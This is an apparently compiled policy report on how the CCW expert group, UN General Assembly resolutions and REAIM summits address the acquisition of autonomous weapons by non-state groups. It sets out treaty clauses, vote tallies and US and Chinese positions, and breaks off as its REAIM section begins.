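# Non-state acquisition of autonomous weapons in multilateral talks: the CCW, the UN General Assembly and the REAIM summits

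## The three forums and the problem of non-state acquisition

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. UN documents often call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. People decide when to activate the weapon and what limits to give it, but nobody picks the particular target or approves the strike. This definition excludes a drone that a pilot steers into a truck using a video feed, and a missile that flies unaided to coordinates an officer chose. Governments have argued for about a decade over how to define these weapons, and some would use a different definition.

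A non-state actor is a person or group not acting for a government, such as a terrorist organisation, an insurgent force or a criminal gang. In Mali, the Tuareg-led separatists are a non-state actor, but Africa Corps, the Russian paramilitary force they are fighting, is not, because Russia's defence ministry created it.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in three main settings. An expert group meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The UN General Assembly has taken up a resolution on the subject each year since 2023. Outside the UN, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. Most discussion in all three settings concerns what states' own armies may do. Non-state acquisition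 has been a side topic, covered in a few phrases, so the wording of those phrases and how far they bind anyone matter a good deal.

### Three routes to a weapon

The simplest way for a non-state group to acquire an autonomous weapon is through a gift or sale from a state. Governments arm groups they favour, sometimes openly and sometimes through intermediaries. A transfer ban addresses this route. Under it, each government promises to supply the weapon only to other governments and writes that promise into its export law. The ban needs no new technology and very little administration, but it depends on each government's willingness to keep its promise.

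Groups can acquire weapons through theft or diversion, without the supplier's consent. They capture them in battle, buy them from corrupt officers, or get them from lawful buyers who pass them on. Governments try to prevent this through stockpile security, which includes guarded stores, serial numbers, inventories, and checks after delivery that the buyer still has the weapons. Autonomous weapons are harder to protect because the part that selects the target is largely software, which can be copied without anything going missing from the inventory. For these weapons, restricting access to the software and being able to disable a lost weapon matter at least as much as physical security.

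The last route is to build the weapon from commercial parts and software. Export controls cover some of this through licences for listed goods and duties on sellers to know their customers. These controls are hard to target when the same goods go to farmers and film crews and much of the software is free to download. CCW delegates have also been wary of restricting civilian technology. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the expert group agreed in 2017 that its work should not hamper civilian research. In 2019 the group added that a possible use in weapons is not by itself a reason to restrict research on autonomy. There are decent reasons for that position, but it leaves governments little room to act on the route that is probably hardest to close.

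### Armed groups and drones

The fullest recent evidence comes from the Sahel. The Reuters investigation *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) cites unpublished figures from the conflict monitor ACLED on JNIM, al Qaeda's affiliate there. JNIM carried out 187 drone attacks between 2023 and mid-November 2026. Including attacks by the separatist Azawad Liberation Front, the total is 235 across four countries. The drones cost a few hundred dollars each. In JNIM's first attack, in September 2023, a quadcopter dropped two improvised bombs on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither exploded. By April 2026 JNIM and the separatists were filming drone strikes on Malian troops and their Russian backers during a joint assault.

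The reporters could not establish where the groups got their drones. Experts told them that the groups bought commercial models, which smugglers brought into the desert and someone then refitted for war. This is roughly the building route. A separatist spokesman also said that Ukrainians trained the group's members in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies that Kyiv supports illegal armed groups, and Reuters could not determine who the trainers were. UN experts have also reported that Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach its West African branches about drones. Training does not fit neatly into any of the three routes, and a ban on handing over weapons would not necessarily cover it.

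These attacks demonstrate remote control, with a distant pilot flying a first-person-view drone through its camera. Corey-Boulet and colleagues trace this technology from Ukraine to Mali. They write that one quadcopter "locks on" to a Russian vehicle, but the phrase describes a video of an attack and is not evidence that software chose the target.

In a second case, Islamic State West Africa Province launched four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian forces in late October 2025. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that armed drones played a key role. ACLED counts 15 uses of attack drones by this group since 2024. Again, an armed drone is not by itself an autonomous weapon, and these groups have not shown that they have software that picks targets. On this evidence, non-state acquisition of autonomous weapons is still a forecast, but it is a plausible one because these groups already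 have the aircraft, the explosives and the practice.

### How each forum decides

The CCW consists of a general convention and five protocols in force, each of which bans or restricts a kind of weapon. Any party may propose another protocol, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A new protocol needs the agreement of all parties and binds only the states that join it. A state entering the CCW must accept at least two protocols but can decline the rest, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. A reluctant government can therefore block a new protocol, or let it pass and not join.

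Agreement here means consensus, which is weaker than unanimity. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, describe consensus as the absence of any formal objection. A state can join a consensus while disliking parts of the text, and can put its reservations on record. The CCW's expert group follows the same rule, and its reports do not create law even when no state objects to them.

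The Review Conference of November 2026 is a typical example of how the consensus rule works. Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts the last night of drafting, when supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another to keep Russia and the United States on board. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the parties ended with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. Løvold plainly sympathizes with the majority, and a defender of the rule would answer that a treaty without the main military powers would not restrain them. Ebo and Prizeman credit consensus with keeping such states in the talks but note that it has also made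 substantive progress difficult.

In the General Assembly, every member has one vote and no member has a veto. Draft resolutions on weapons go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, and then to the full Assembly. Voting is routine. At the eightieth session, which opened in 2025, the committee voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted and took 160 further votes on single paragraphs, by Ebo and Prizeman's count. Paragraph votes let a government oppose one passage and support the rest, so the record can show which passages it objected to. Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, the resolutions are generally recommendations. Diplomats are also less inclined to reuse language from a contested vote as settled text in later talks.

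A General Assembly vote can still lead indirectly to binding law. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional arms. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The vote opened the treaty for states to join, and only those that joined took on its obligations.

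Each REAIM summit closes with a voluntary document that governments can choose to endorse. They do not vote on it, and a government that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it but cannot block it. Endorsement is a political commitment with no legal force, so the list of endorsing governments is most of what there is to analyse. A government's absence from the list is harder to interpret than a "no" vote, since it may have objected to the text, not finished its internal review, or not attended the summit.

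### Three strengths of text

Texts from the three forums differ a great deal in what they ask of governments. Three strengths cover the range:

1. **A stated concern.** Governments record their worry that autonomous weapons may reach non-state actors. The usual place is a preambular paragraph, an opening paragraph that gives background and requires nothing. The non-state clause in the General Assembly's resolutions is of this kind.
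2. **A duty to consider a risk.** A government that develops or buys a weapon should weigh the chance that terrorists will get it. Having done so, it may go ahead. The CCW expert group's 2019 guiding principle on terrorist acquisition asks for this, without legal force.
3. **A binding ban on transfer.** Parties to a treaty may not supply the weapon to non-state actors, whatever they think of the risk in a given case.

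A duty to consider a risk can also be legally binding. Under Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty, an exporting state must assess whether the arms could help someone commit a terrorist offence, and must refuse the export if it finds an overriding risk. China joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed it in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it did not intend to become a party.

The CCW already has two models for the binding ban. One is Protocol IV of 1995, which outlaws laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Under Article 1, the parties "shall not transfer such weapons to any State or non-State entity". They agreed to this before anyone had used such a weapon, and UNODA presents it as an example of a pre-emptive ban. The clause covers non-state actors only because the weapon itself is illegal, which rules out transfers to anyone.

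Amended Protocol II, on mines and booby-traps, is the closer precedent. Many mines remain lawful under it and states may still trade them, but in Article 8 each party undertakes not to transfer any mine to "any recipient other than a State or a State agency" authorized to receive it. A military power that wants autonomous weapons could accept a similar clause without giving up any that it plans to field.

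China consented to both Amended Protocol II and Protocol IV on 4 November 1998. The United States consented to Amended Protocol II on 24 May 1999, but to Protocol IV only on 21 January 2009. The dates come from two entries in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* and *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. The American declaration on Protocol IV concerns how to judge a commander's decisions. China's declarations on Amended Protocol II concern technical standards and the definition of an anti-personnel mine. Neither country used these declarations to loosen the transfer clauses.

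The history of small arms suggests that not all governments would agree to a ban on arming non-state actors. At the 2001 UN conference on the illicit trade in small arms, John Bolton, then a US under-secretary of state, opposed limiting the trade to governments because this would rule out help for an oppressed group facing a genocidal government. In 2006 the first review conference of the resulting programme ended without an outcome document, and Ebo and Prizeman name transfers to non-state actors as one of the two disputes responsible. The United States had already accepted such a limit for mines. One plausible reason for the difference is that governments send rifles to rebel forces they want to win, and cheap drones may now be closer to rifles than to mines in that respect.

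Even a perfect transfer ban would close only one of the three routes. Amended Protocol II defines transfer as moving mines across a border and handing over ownership and control, so the term does not cover a workshop that makes its own. UNODA reports that the use of improvised explosive devices has "increased dramatically", and the protocol's parties have been discussing how to respond. The protocol regulates how parties to a conflict, including armed groups, use these devices, but those rules apply only once a group has acquired them.

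Security Council resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to deny support to non-state actors seeking weapons and to keep domestic controls against the spread of such weapons, but it covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery.

A CCW protocol, by contrast, binds only the states that join it. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties to the convention as of March 2025, of which 111 had joined Protocol IV and 107 Amended Protocol II. Mali has belonged to both protocols since 2001. Nigeria signed the convention in 1982 but has never become a party. Iran, which Western governments accuse of supplying drones to armed groups in the Middle East, has neither signed nor joined it.

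## The CCW expert group: what it has said about terrorists and proliferation

The CCW's parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, and delegates met in Geneva each spring from 2014 to 2016. They spent most of the meetings on definitions, human control and international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how the parties to a war may fight. Terrorists came up as one of several security concerns, along with an arms race and the possibility that governments would go to war more readily if machines did the fighting. The 2016 meeting recommended a formal expert group and listed proliferation to and by non-state actors among the further issues that the group might take up. The group first met in November 2017.

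### Principle (f)

In August 2018 the expert group agreed on ten guiding principles, one of which deals with terrorists. A year later it added an eleventh, on how people and machines interact, and the terrorism principle became principle (f). The CCW's parties endorsed all eleven in November 2019.

Under principle (f), governments "developing or acquiring new weapons systems based on emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS should consider "physical security", "appropriate non-physical safeguards (including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing)", "the risk of acquisition by terrorist groups" and "the risk of proliferation".

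This is only a duty to consider the risk, so a government does not have to show that the risk is small or publish its reasoning. Diplomats also use "should" for recommendations and keep "shall" for treaty obligations. The group affirmed the principles without prejudice to later discussions, so no government gave up a negotiating position by accepting them.

The principle is most useful against theft because it refers to security. It fits gifts and sales less well, because a government that supplies weapons to a rebel group is not developing or acquiring them at that moment, although it should have thought about proliferation earlier. The principle does not cover a group that builds its own weapon in a workshop.

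### Would a ban keep the weapons from terrorists?

The argument that governments should ban autonomous weapons because terrorists will otherwise get them came largely from researchers. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had spoken at the 2015 expert meeting, signed an open letter that July with the physicist Max Tegmark and many people in the field. They wrote that autonomous weapons need no rare or costly raw materials, so every major military could mass-produce them cheaply, and it would "only be a matter of time until they appear on the black market". In August 2017, founders of robotics and AI companies sent the CCW a letter warning of weapons that despots and terrorists would use against innocent people. That November, while the expert group held its first session, Russell and other campaigners showed the film *Slaughterbots* in Geneva. In it, unknown attackers send swarms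 of palm-sized drones to kill politicians and students.

The worry about autonomous weapons differs from the one about rifles because an attack needs far fewer people. A group with a thousand rifles needs a thousand people to fire them, and a thousand piloted drones need a lot of pilots. If software picks the targets, a handful of people could launch all thousand drones at once. Such a group could hardly manufacture that many weapons itself, so it would have to get them from somebody who does. This is the case for stopping production before an arms industry grows up around these weapons.

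Critics answered that a treaty binds states and would not stop an armed group from buying the parts in a shop. Evan Ackerman, a technology journalist, made this point in *IEEE Spectrum* within days of the 2015 letter. Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group that drafted American policy on autonomous weapons, argued in the same magazine in December 2017 that the film rested on four doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny killer drones, that no defence against them would work, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could run large coordinated attacks.

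Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues replied a month later. They argued mainly that a treaty stopping arms manufacturers from making autonomous weapons would remove the supply needed for a mass attack, even if a few people still built weapons at home.

That reply is good for very large attacks but much weaker for the attacks that armed groups actually carry out. JNIM's drones in the Sahel appear to be refitted commercial aircraft, and the group would mainly need software to make one autonomous. Autonomous weapons would also be harder to control than chemical weapons, which supporters of a ban often cite as a comparison. Both are within reach of a competent amateur, and terrorists have rarely used chemical weapons. But governments can license and track the ingredients of nerve gas because few people have a legitimate use for them, whereas cameras and processors are in many ordinary products.

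Most supporters of this argument in Geneva now favour what Switzerland's delegation calls a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The argument also fits that approach poorly, because armies could still buy cheap, accurate systems in large numbers, and those could reach the black market as easily as any others. To deal with terrorists, a two-tier treaty would need further rules, such as a requirement for secure storage or a limit on who may receive the weapons, like the clause on mines in Amended Protocol II.

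### The paragraph on transfer

After 2019 the expert group turned to what measures it might propose. According to Digital Watch, delegations' proposals ranged from a binding treaty to no further legal measures. In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined governments' proposals into a single draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it after each round.

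Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Two months later Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a working paper with 44 sponsors. These included Nigeria, which faces armed drones from Islamic State's West African branch, but not the United States or China. By the end of the March 2026 session, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate.

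The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, has five parts and contains no mention of terrorists, non-state actors, proliferation or unauthorised access. The concerns in principle (f) had dropped out as a separate topic. Four provisions would still have affected armed groups in some way:

- **Use by armed groups.** IHL applies in civil wars as well as wars between states, and the draft places responsibility on "parties to armed conflict" as well as on states. This covers an insurgent force that uses an autonomous weapon, but not how it got one.
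- **Violations by private persons.** States must take steps to prevent and suppress violations of international law involving these weapons by anyone under their jurisdiction. A government could cite this when it prosecutes an attacker. It is less clear that building such a weapon in a garage violates international law in the first place.
- **Deactivation.** States should ensure that people can switch a weapon off in good time, or that it can destroy or disable itself. The purpose is control over the weapon's effects, though a self-disabling weapon is also less valuable to a thief.
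- **Manufacture and transfer.** States "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL.

Only the last of these dealt directly with supply, and it restricted transfers according to the weapon, not the recipient. It would have barred a government from giving rebels a system that could not tell soldiers from civilians, but not from giving them an accurate one. Amended Protocol II, by contrast, restricts mine transfers according to who receives them.

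The paragraph also had an exception for weapons kept for training and for developing countermeasures. In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) reports that several observers called this a loophole at an online consultation in January. In den Bosch said he had taken the exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. One participant, who wanted the whole paragraph removed, replied that he had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties.

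In den Bosch removed the December provision on manufacture and transfer in September, for a different reason. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records him presenting a new draft on 3 September, the day before the group's mandate ran out. He had deleted what was then paragraph 34. He said some delegations, which he did not name, could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty. Changing it to "should" risked "watering down existing obligations", so he took the paragraph out and suggested that it might return in future negotiations. Austria described the deleted paragraph as the one on "manufacturing and other issues". That description, the disputed "shall" and the paragraph order all match the December provision.

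Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not hold up the report over it. Armenia said it would have welcomed language on the risks of transfer and "possible diversion of such systems", but did not mention terrorists. Armenia lost a war in 2020 to Azerbaijan, which had bought much of its drone fleet abroad, so it may have been thinking of sales between governments at least as much as of armed groups.

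The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch summarized the agreed elements for the Review Conference's preparatory committee the following week, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements cover a description of autonomous weapons, the application of IHL, prohibitions, human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. He listed nothing on transfer, proliferation, unauthorised access or non-state actors. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. But India's ambassador said the elements "build upon and concretize" the 11 guiding principles, which seems to overstate what they add to principle (f).

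The agreed description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, regardless of why it was designed. Shortly before adoption, In den Bosch put this reading on record in a session that the United Nations transcribed. A camera drone refitted with explosives and target-selection software should therefore count, even though its manufacturer never meant it as a weapon. If governments eventually agree on rules about supply, they will at least have a description that covers improvised weapons.

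Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, and said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. It also wanted nothing in the report to affect legitimate research and industry or to require the sharing of source code.

### The American position

The United States mainly argues that existing law is enough. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it said it had seen no need for a working definition of autonomous weapons because IHL applies to the use of any weapon system, but had since come to think that the lack of agreement on what these weapons are was dividing the expert group. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a binding instrument. According to the outlet, the United States fears that a treaty would hobble the countries that comply with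 it, which is close to the critics' point about terrorists.

*The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March 2026 American delegates also rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. By September they had accepted a text that used both "control" and "human judgment", and praised it as a critical advance.

The United States has accepted the group's agreed language on terrorists. It joined the consensus on the guiding principles, and its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) reaffirmed its support for the group's earlier conclusions. The Pentagon's rules are stricter than principle (f). Its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons required designers to include anti-tamper mechanisms and information security, in proportion to the harm that could follow if "unauthorized parties" gained control, and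 it put foreign sales through the usual security reviews. The United States therefore already does much of what a modest international rule on theft would require. But it objects to a new treaty, which is the only way a limit on transfers could become binding.

### China's definition of an unacceptable system

China has sounded more open to a treaty. In April 2018 its delegation called for a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It made clear that the ban would cover only use, so states could have kept developing and producing the weapons. A ban on use also does not by itself stop anyone from selling them.

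China's position paper of the same month described the weapons it had in mind by five characteristics:

1. **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough of a charge to kill.
2. **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any stage of the task.
3. **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
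5. **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond what people expected.

A 2022 working paper kept the five characteristics but applied them to "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which China would prohibit. "Acceptable" ones can be highly autonomous if they stay under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with IHL.

The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, and hardly any weapon does. No army would want a weapon that it cannot stop and that kills regardless of the target. A terrorist group might not mind the indiscriminate killing, but its weapon would probably lack some of the other characteristics. For example, a quadcopter that recognises human shapes and dives at them does not improve itself, and its builder could easily fit an off switch. The definition therefore leaves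 out the cheap weapons that worry people most, whoever holds them.

In a December 2021 position paper on military uses of AI, China asked countries to take the measures necessary to reduce the risk that such uses would proliferate. The request was general, and China proposed no rule on transfers in the paper. Neither China nor the United States mentioned terrorists or proliferation when the September 2026 preparatory committee discussed the group's report.

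### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran past its planned end into the early hours of 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on a set of rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

The United States had proposed a much slower plan on 4 November. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes a working paper that proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. The United States argued that governments could adopt and update such an instrument more quickly than a treaty as technology changed, and would avoid having one set of rules for countries that ratified a treaty and another for everyone else. It also said that autonomous functions can reduce the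 risk to civilians. The argument about speed has some merit, but five years of preparation weakens it.

In September, Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also accepted the rules of procedure only on condition that non-governmental organisations made no accusations against states, according to the opening session's transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). In November, Russian objections to the rules forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, as The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports.

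China kept a lower profile. At the preparatory committee it had supported "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate", but did not say whether the rules should be binding. It was not among the seven sponsors. The News International names the United States, Russia and Israel, but not China, as opponents of binding rules. At most, this shows that China wanted the talks to continue under the consensus rule and left others to object publicly.

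The compromise mandate gives the expert group two years and leaves the instrument's legal form open. The group will meet in March and in August and September 2027. A paragraph on transfer could return at those meetings, as In den Bosch suggested, but the dispute that led to its removal is unresolved. A transfer rule in a binding protocol would normally use "shall". If the United States gets the non-binding instrument it wants, supporters of a transfer rule will probably have to settle for "should", which would give them about as much as principle (f) did in 2019.

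## The General Assembly resolutions: the clause on non-state actors and the US and Chinese votes

While the expert group worked by consensus in Geneva, governments that wanted faster progress, led by Austria, took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons systems in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and its First Committee approved a fourth draft in autumn 2026. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third. China abstained on all three.

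| Resolution | First Committee vote (for-against-abstaining) | United States | China | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164-5-8 | For | Abstained | The Secretary-General should collect governments' views |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161-3-13 | For | Abstained | States should hold informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156-5-8 | Against | Abstained | CCW parties should complete the expert group's elements |

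The Secretary-General, António Guterres, published his report on governments' views in 2024 as document A/79/88. In October 2023, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had already called for new law, and he wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2023), an international campaign coalition. The 2025 resolution recalls his report and notes his calls for a treaty, but contains no measure on non-state actors.

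The 2024 resolution brought all states into the talks for the first time, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reported. That could help address non-state acquisition, because governments outside the CCW, such as Iran, could take part. But in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate dismisses the consultations as a repeat of well-known positions by a limited number of states.

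In the full Assembly, the first resolution passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The second got 166 votes. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the opponents and names 15 countries that abstained, including China, India, Israel and Ukraine. The forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* notes that five of the 166 supporters, including Botswana and Grenada, had not voted yes in the committee a month earlier. Delegations often miss votes, so a small change in the total is poor evidence that any country has changed its position.

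The same caution applies to the 2026 draft. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports seven more votes for it than in 2025, but the total does not show how the United States or China voted. The full Assembly adopted the earlier resolutions on 22 December 2023, 2 December 2024 and 1 December 2025, so a vote on the fourth would normally come in December. No news report of one seems to have appeared by 5 December 2026.

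### What the clause covers

Resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), mentions non-state actors in its fourth preambular paragraph. The paragraph lists possible harms: an arms race, worse conflicts and humanitarian crises, miscalculation, a lower threshold for going to war, and finally "proliferation, including to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". The first resolution, in 2023, mentioned non-state actors, and the sponsors added "unauthorized recipients" later.

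The clause is broader than principle (f) of the CCW's guiding principles, which names only terrorist groups as recipients. "Non-State actors" also covers criminal gangs and rebel forces, including rebels whom some government would like to arm. "Unauthorized recipients" could include a government that obtains weapons in breach of an embargo. Because the sponsors wrote "proliferation" rather than "transfer", the concern arguably extends to groups that build their own weapons. But the clause is also weaker, since it contains no request that governments even consider the risk.

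None of the four operative paragraphs mentions non-state actors, terrorists or proliferation:

1. The Assembly calls for a comprehensive approach to "the full range of challenges and concerns", including security, and encourages further exchanges.
2. It stresses the urgent need to address those concerns in the context of the CCW, and to bring more states into the convention.
3. It calls on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the expert group's elements, "with a view to future negotiations".
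4. It puts the subject on its agenda for 2026.

It is fair to read the "full range" of concerns as including proliferation, because the preamble lists it. Even so, the resolution only leaves the problem to the expert group in Geneva, which later agreed elements that include nothing on transfer or non-state actors. The call for more states to join the CCW may do more good in the long run, since only parties to the convention can join a future protocol.

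The Assembly has gone further on weapons of mass destruction. In 2002 it adopted the first of a series of resolutions, proposed by India, on keeping such weapons from terrorists. In the operative paragraphs it urges all members to strengthen their national measures to prevent terrorists from acquiring them. This is only a recommendation, but it gives governments something to do. Austria and its partners could write a similar paragraph about autonomous weapons without waiting for agreement on a treaty.

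### The paragraph votes of 6 November 2025

The First Committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the 2025 draft, known as L.41, before voting on the whole text. Its secretary had just read out a corrected version of the non-state paragraph, so delegates had heard the exact wording. China abstained in each of the votes below, which are taken from the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

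| Part of the draft | Subject | For-against-abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preambular 1 | Earlier resolutions | 144-1-9 | For |
| Preambular 2 | International law applies, including human rights law | 140-0-9 | For |
| Preambular 3 | Humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns | 144-0-8 | For |
| Preambular 4 | Arms race, escalation, proliferation to non-state actors | 143-0-8 | For |
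| Preambular 8 | Connection with talks on military AI | 140-2-8 | For |
| Preambular 9 | Contributions from outside organisations | 142-0-8 | For |
| Preambular 10 | The Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | 135-3-14 | Against |
| Preambular 12 | His report and the New York consultations | 137-1-15 | Against |
| Operative 1 | Comprehensive approach and further exchanges | 142-0-10 | For |
| Operative 3 | Completing the elements, with a view to negotiations | 135-5-13 | Against |
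| Operative 4 | A place on the 2026 agenda | 140-4-8 | Against |
| Whole draft | | 156-5-8 | Against |

No government voted against the paragraph on non-state actors. The eight that abstained were Argentina, Belarus, China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Thirteen governments opposed the whole draft or abstained on it, and three of them (the United States, Nicaragua and Poland) voted for this paragraph.

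The paragraph got 13 fewer votes than the whole draft because 16 of the draft's supporters did not vote on it. They include Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, which are all fighting jihadist groups. These three skipped all eleven paragraph votes and then voted for the draft, so their absence does not show indifference to this clause. Mali had voted against the first resolution in 2023.

### What the American votes show

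The United States opposed four paragraphs, which concern a future treaty or further UN work on the subject. It was the only country to vote against the paragraph on the Secretary-General's report and the New York consultations. It accepted the call for a comprehensive approach and the paragraphs describing the dangers of autonomous weapons. It therefore did not reject the concern about non-state actors when it voted against the whole draft.

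Its vote for the clause is only weak evidence of commitment, though, because a government can vote for it and still want to be free to arm a group it favours. John Bolton roughly defended that freedom for small arms in 2001.

The American votes that day were also somewhat inconsistent. In the morning the United States voted against a human rights paragraph in a draft on military AI and told the committee that it did not accept human rights law as relevant to that topic. In the afternoon it supported the paragraph in L.41 affirming that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons. The delegation may have seen a difference between the two drafts that it did not explain, or it may have read one less closely than the other.

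American delegates did not explain their vote on L.41 when the committee adopted it. Their other votes suggest a broad objection to UN disarmament work after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The United States cast the only vote against the 2025 resolution on the nuclear test-ban treaty, which passed 172-1-4, and the only vote against the one on the Disarmament Commission's report. At the same meeting, it complained about costly sessions that produced little. This would explain why it opposed keeping the subject on the agenda for another year. Its votes against the treaty language fit the position it has long taken in Geneva.

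### China's reasons for abstaining

China did explain its votes, but did not mention proliferation or non-state actors. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025) records two reasons. China said that the CCW is the appropriate forum and that governments should avoid disrupting the expert group. It also said that the draft overlooked "the core element of lethality" and so widened the discussion from lethal autonomous weapons to autonomous weapons in general. The delegate then listed all eleven paragraphs and gave the same explanation for every abstention.

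China's argument about the forum was weaker in 2025 than a year earlier, because the sponsors had not scheduled any new consultations in New York and had asked the CCW's parties to finish the work. India also considers the CCW the right forum for these talks. It voted against the first resolution and abstained on the second, but voted for the third and acknowledged the sponsors' efforts to accommodate its concerns.

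The point about lethality is stronger. The resolution's title refers to lethal weapons, but its paragraph on non-state actors refers to autonomous weapons of any kind, so it would cover a small autonomous drone that an armed group used to damage radar equipment or power lines. China's own definition requires a charge large enough to kill, which could exclude some of these drones.

China abstained on every paragraph, so its abstention on this one doesn't show that it disagrees with it. In the same statement, China called the CCW's 11 guiding principles an "important consensus". They include principle (f), so China has accepted slightly stronger language on terrorists in the CCW than the General Assembly clause it abstained on. It also said that governments should agree on the defining characteristics of these weapons and then negotiate a binding instrument.

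Russia came closest to objecting to the clause itself. Its delegate complained that the sponsors had presented autonomous weapons only as risks and threats, and cited the fourth preambular paragraph as an example. He argued that such weapons can be far more effective than a human operator and can make errors less likely. He did not dispute that armed groups might acquire them.

### The resolutions on military AI

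The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor a separate series of resolutions on AI in the military domain, a subject that includes intelligence and planning as well as weapons. The United States voted for the first, 79/239, in 2024. In November 2025 it voted against the next one, draft L.46, which the First Committee adopted by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China voted for the draft and for all 14 paragraphs that the committee voted on separately.

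The American delegate told the committee that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The United States thought the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology and over American forces. The main new element in the draft was far more limited: a three-day informal meeting in Geneva in 2026, for which the Secretariat estimated extra costs of about $78,000. But the sponsors described the resolution as part of a step-by-step process and deliberately left the endpoint open, so it was reasonable to ask where the process might lead.

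The American objection concerns the UN's role, regardless of who uses the technology, so it could apply to a UN measure against terrorists' use of AI as well as to one on armies, at least if the measure involved controls on the technology itself. The United States said it still welcomed work with other countries on military AI outside the UN. Of the 14 paragraphs, it supported only operative paragraph 4, which Russia had criticised for promoting regional formats and, above all, the REAIM summits.

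## The REAIM summits: what the three documents say and who endorsed them

The Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsor the UN resolutions on military AI, also started the REAIM summits. Companies, academics and campaigners attend alongside governments, and the closing documents cover armed forces' use of AI in general.

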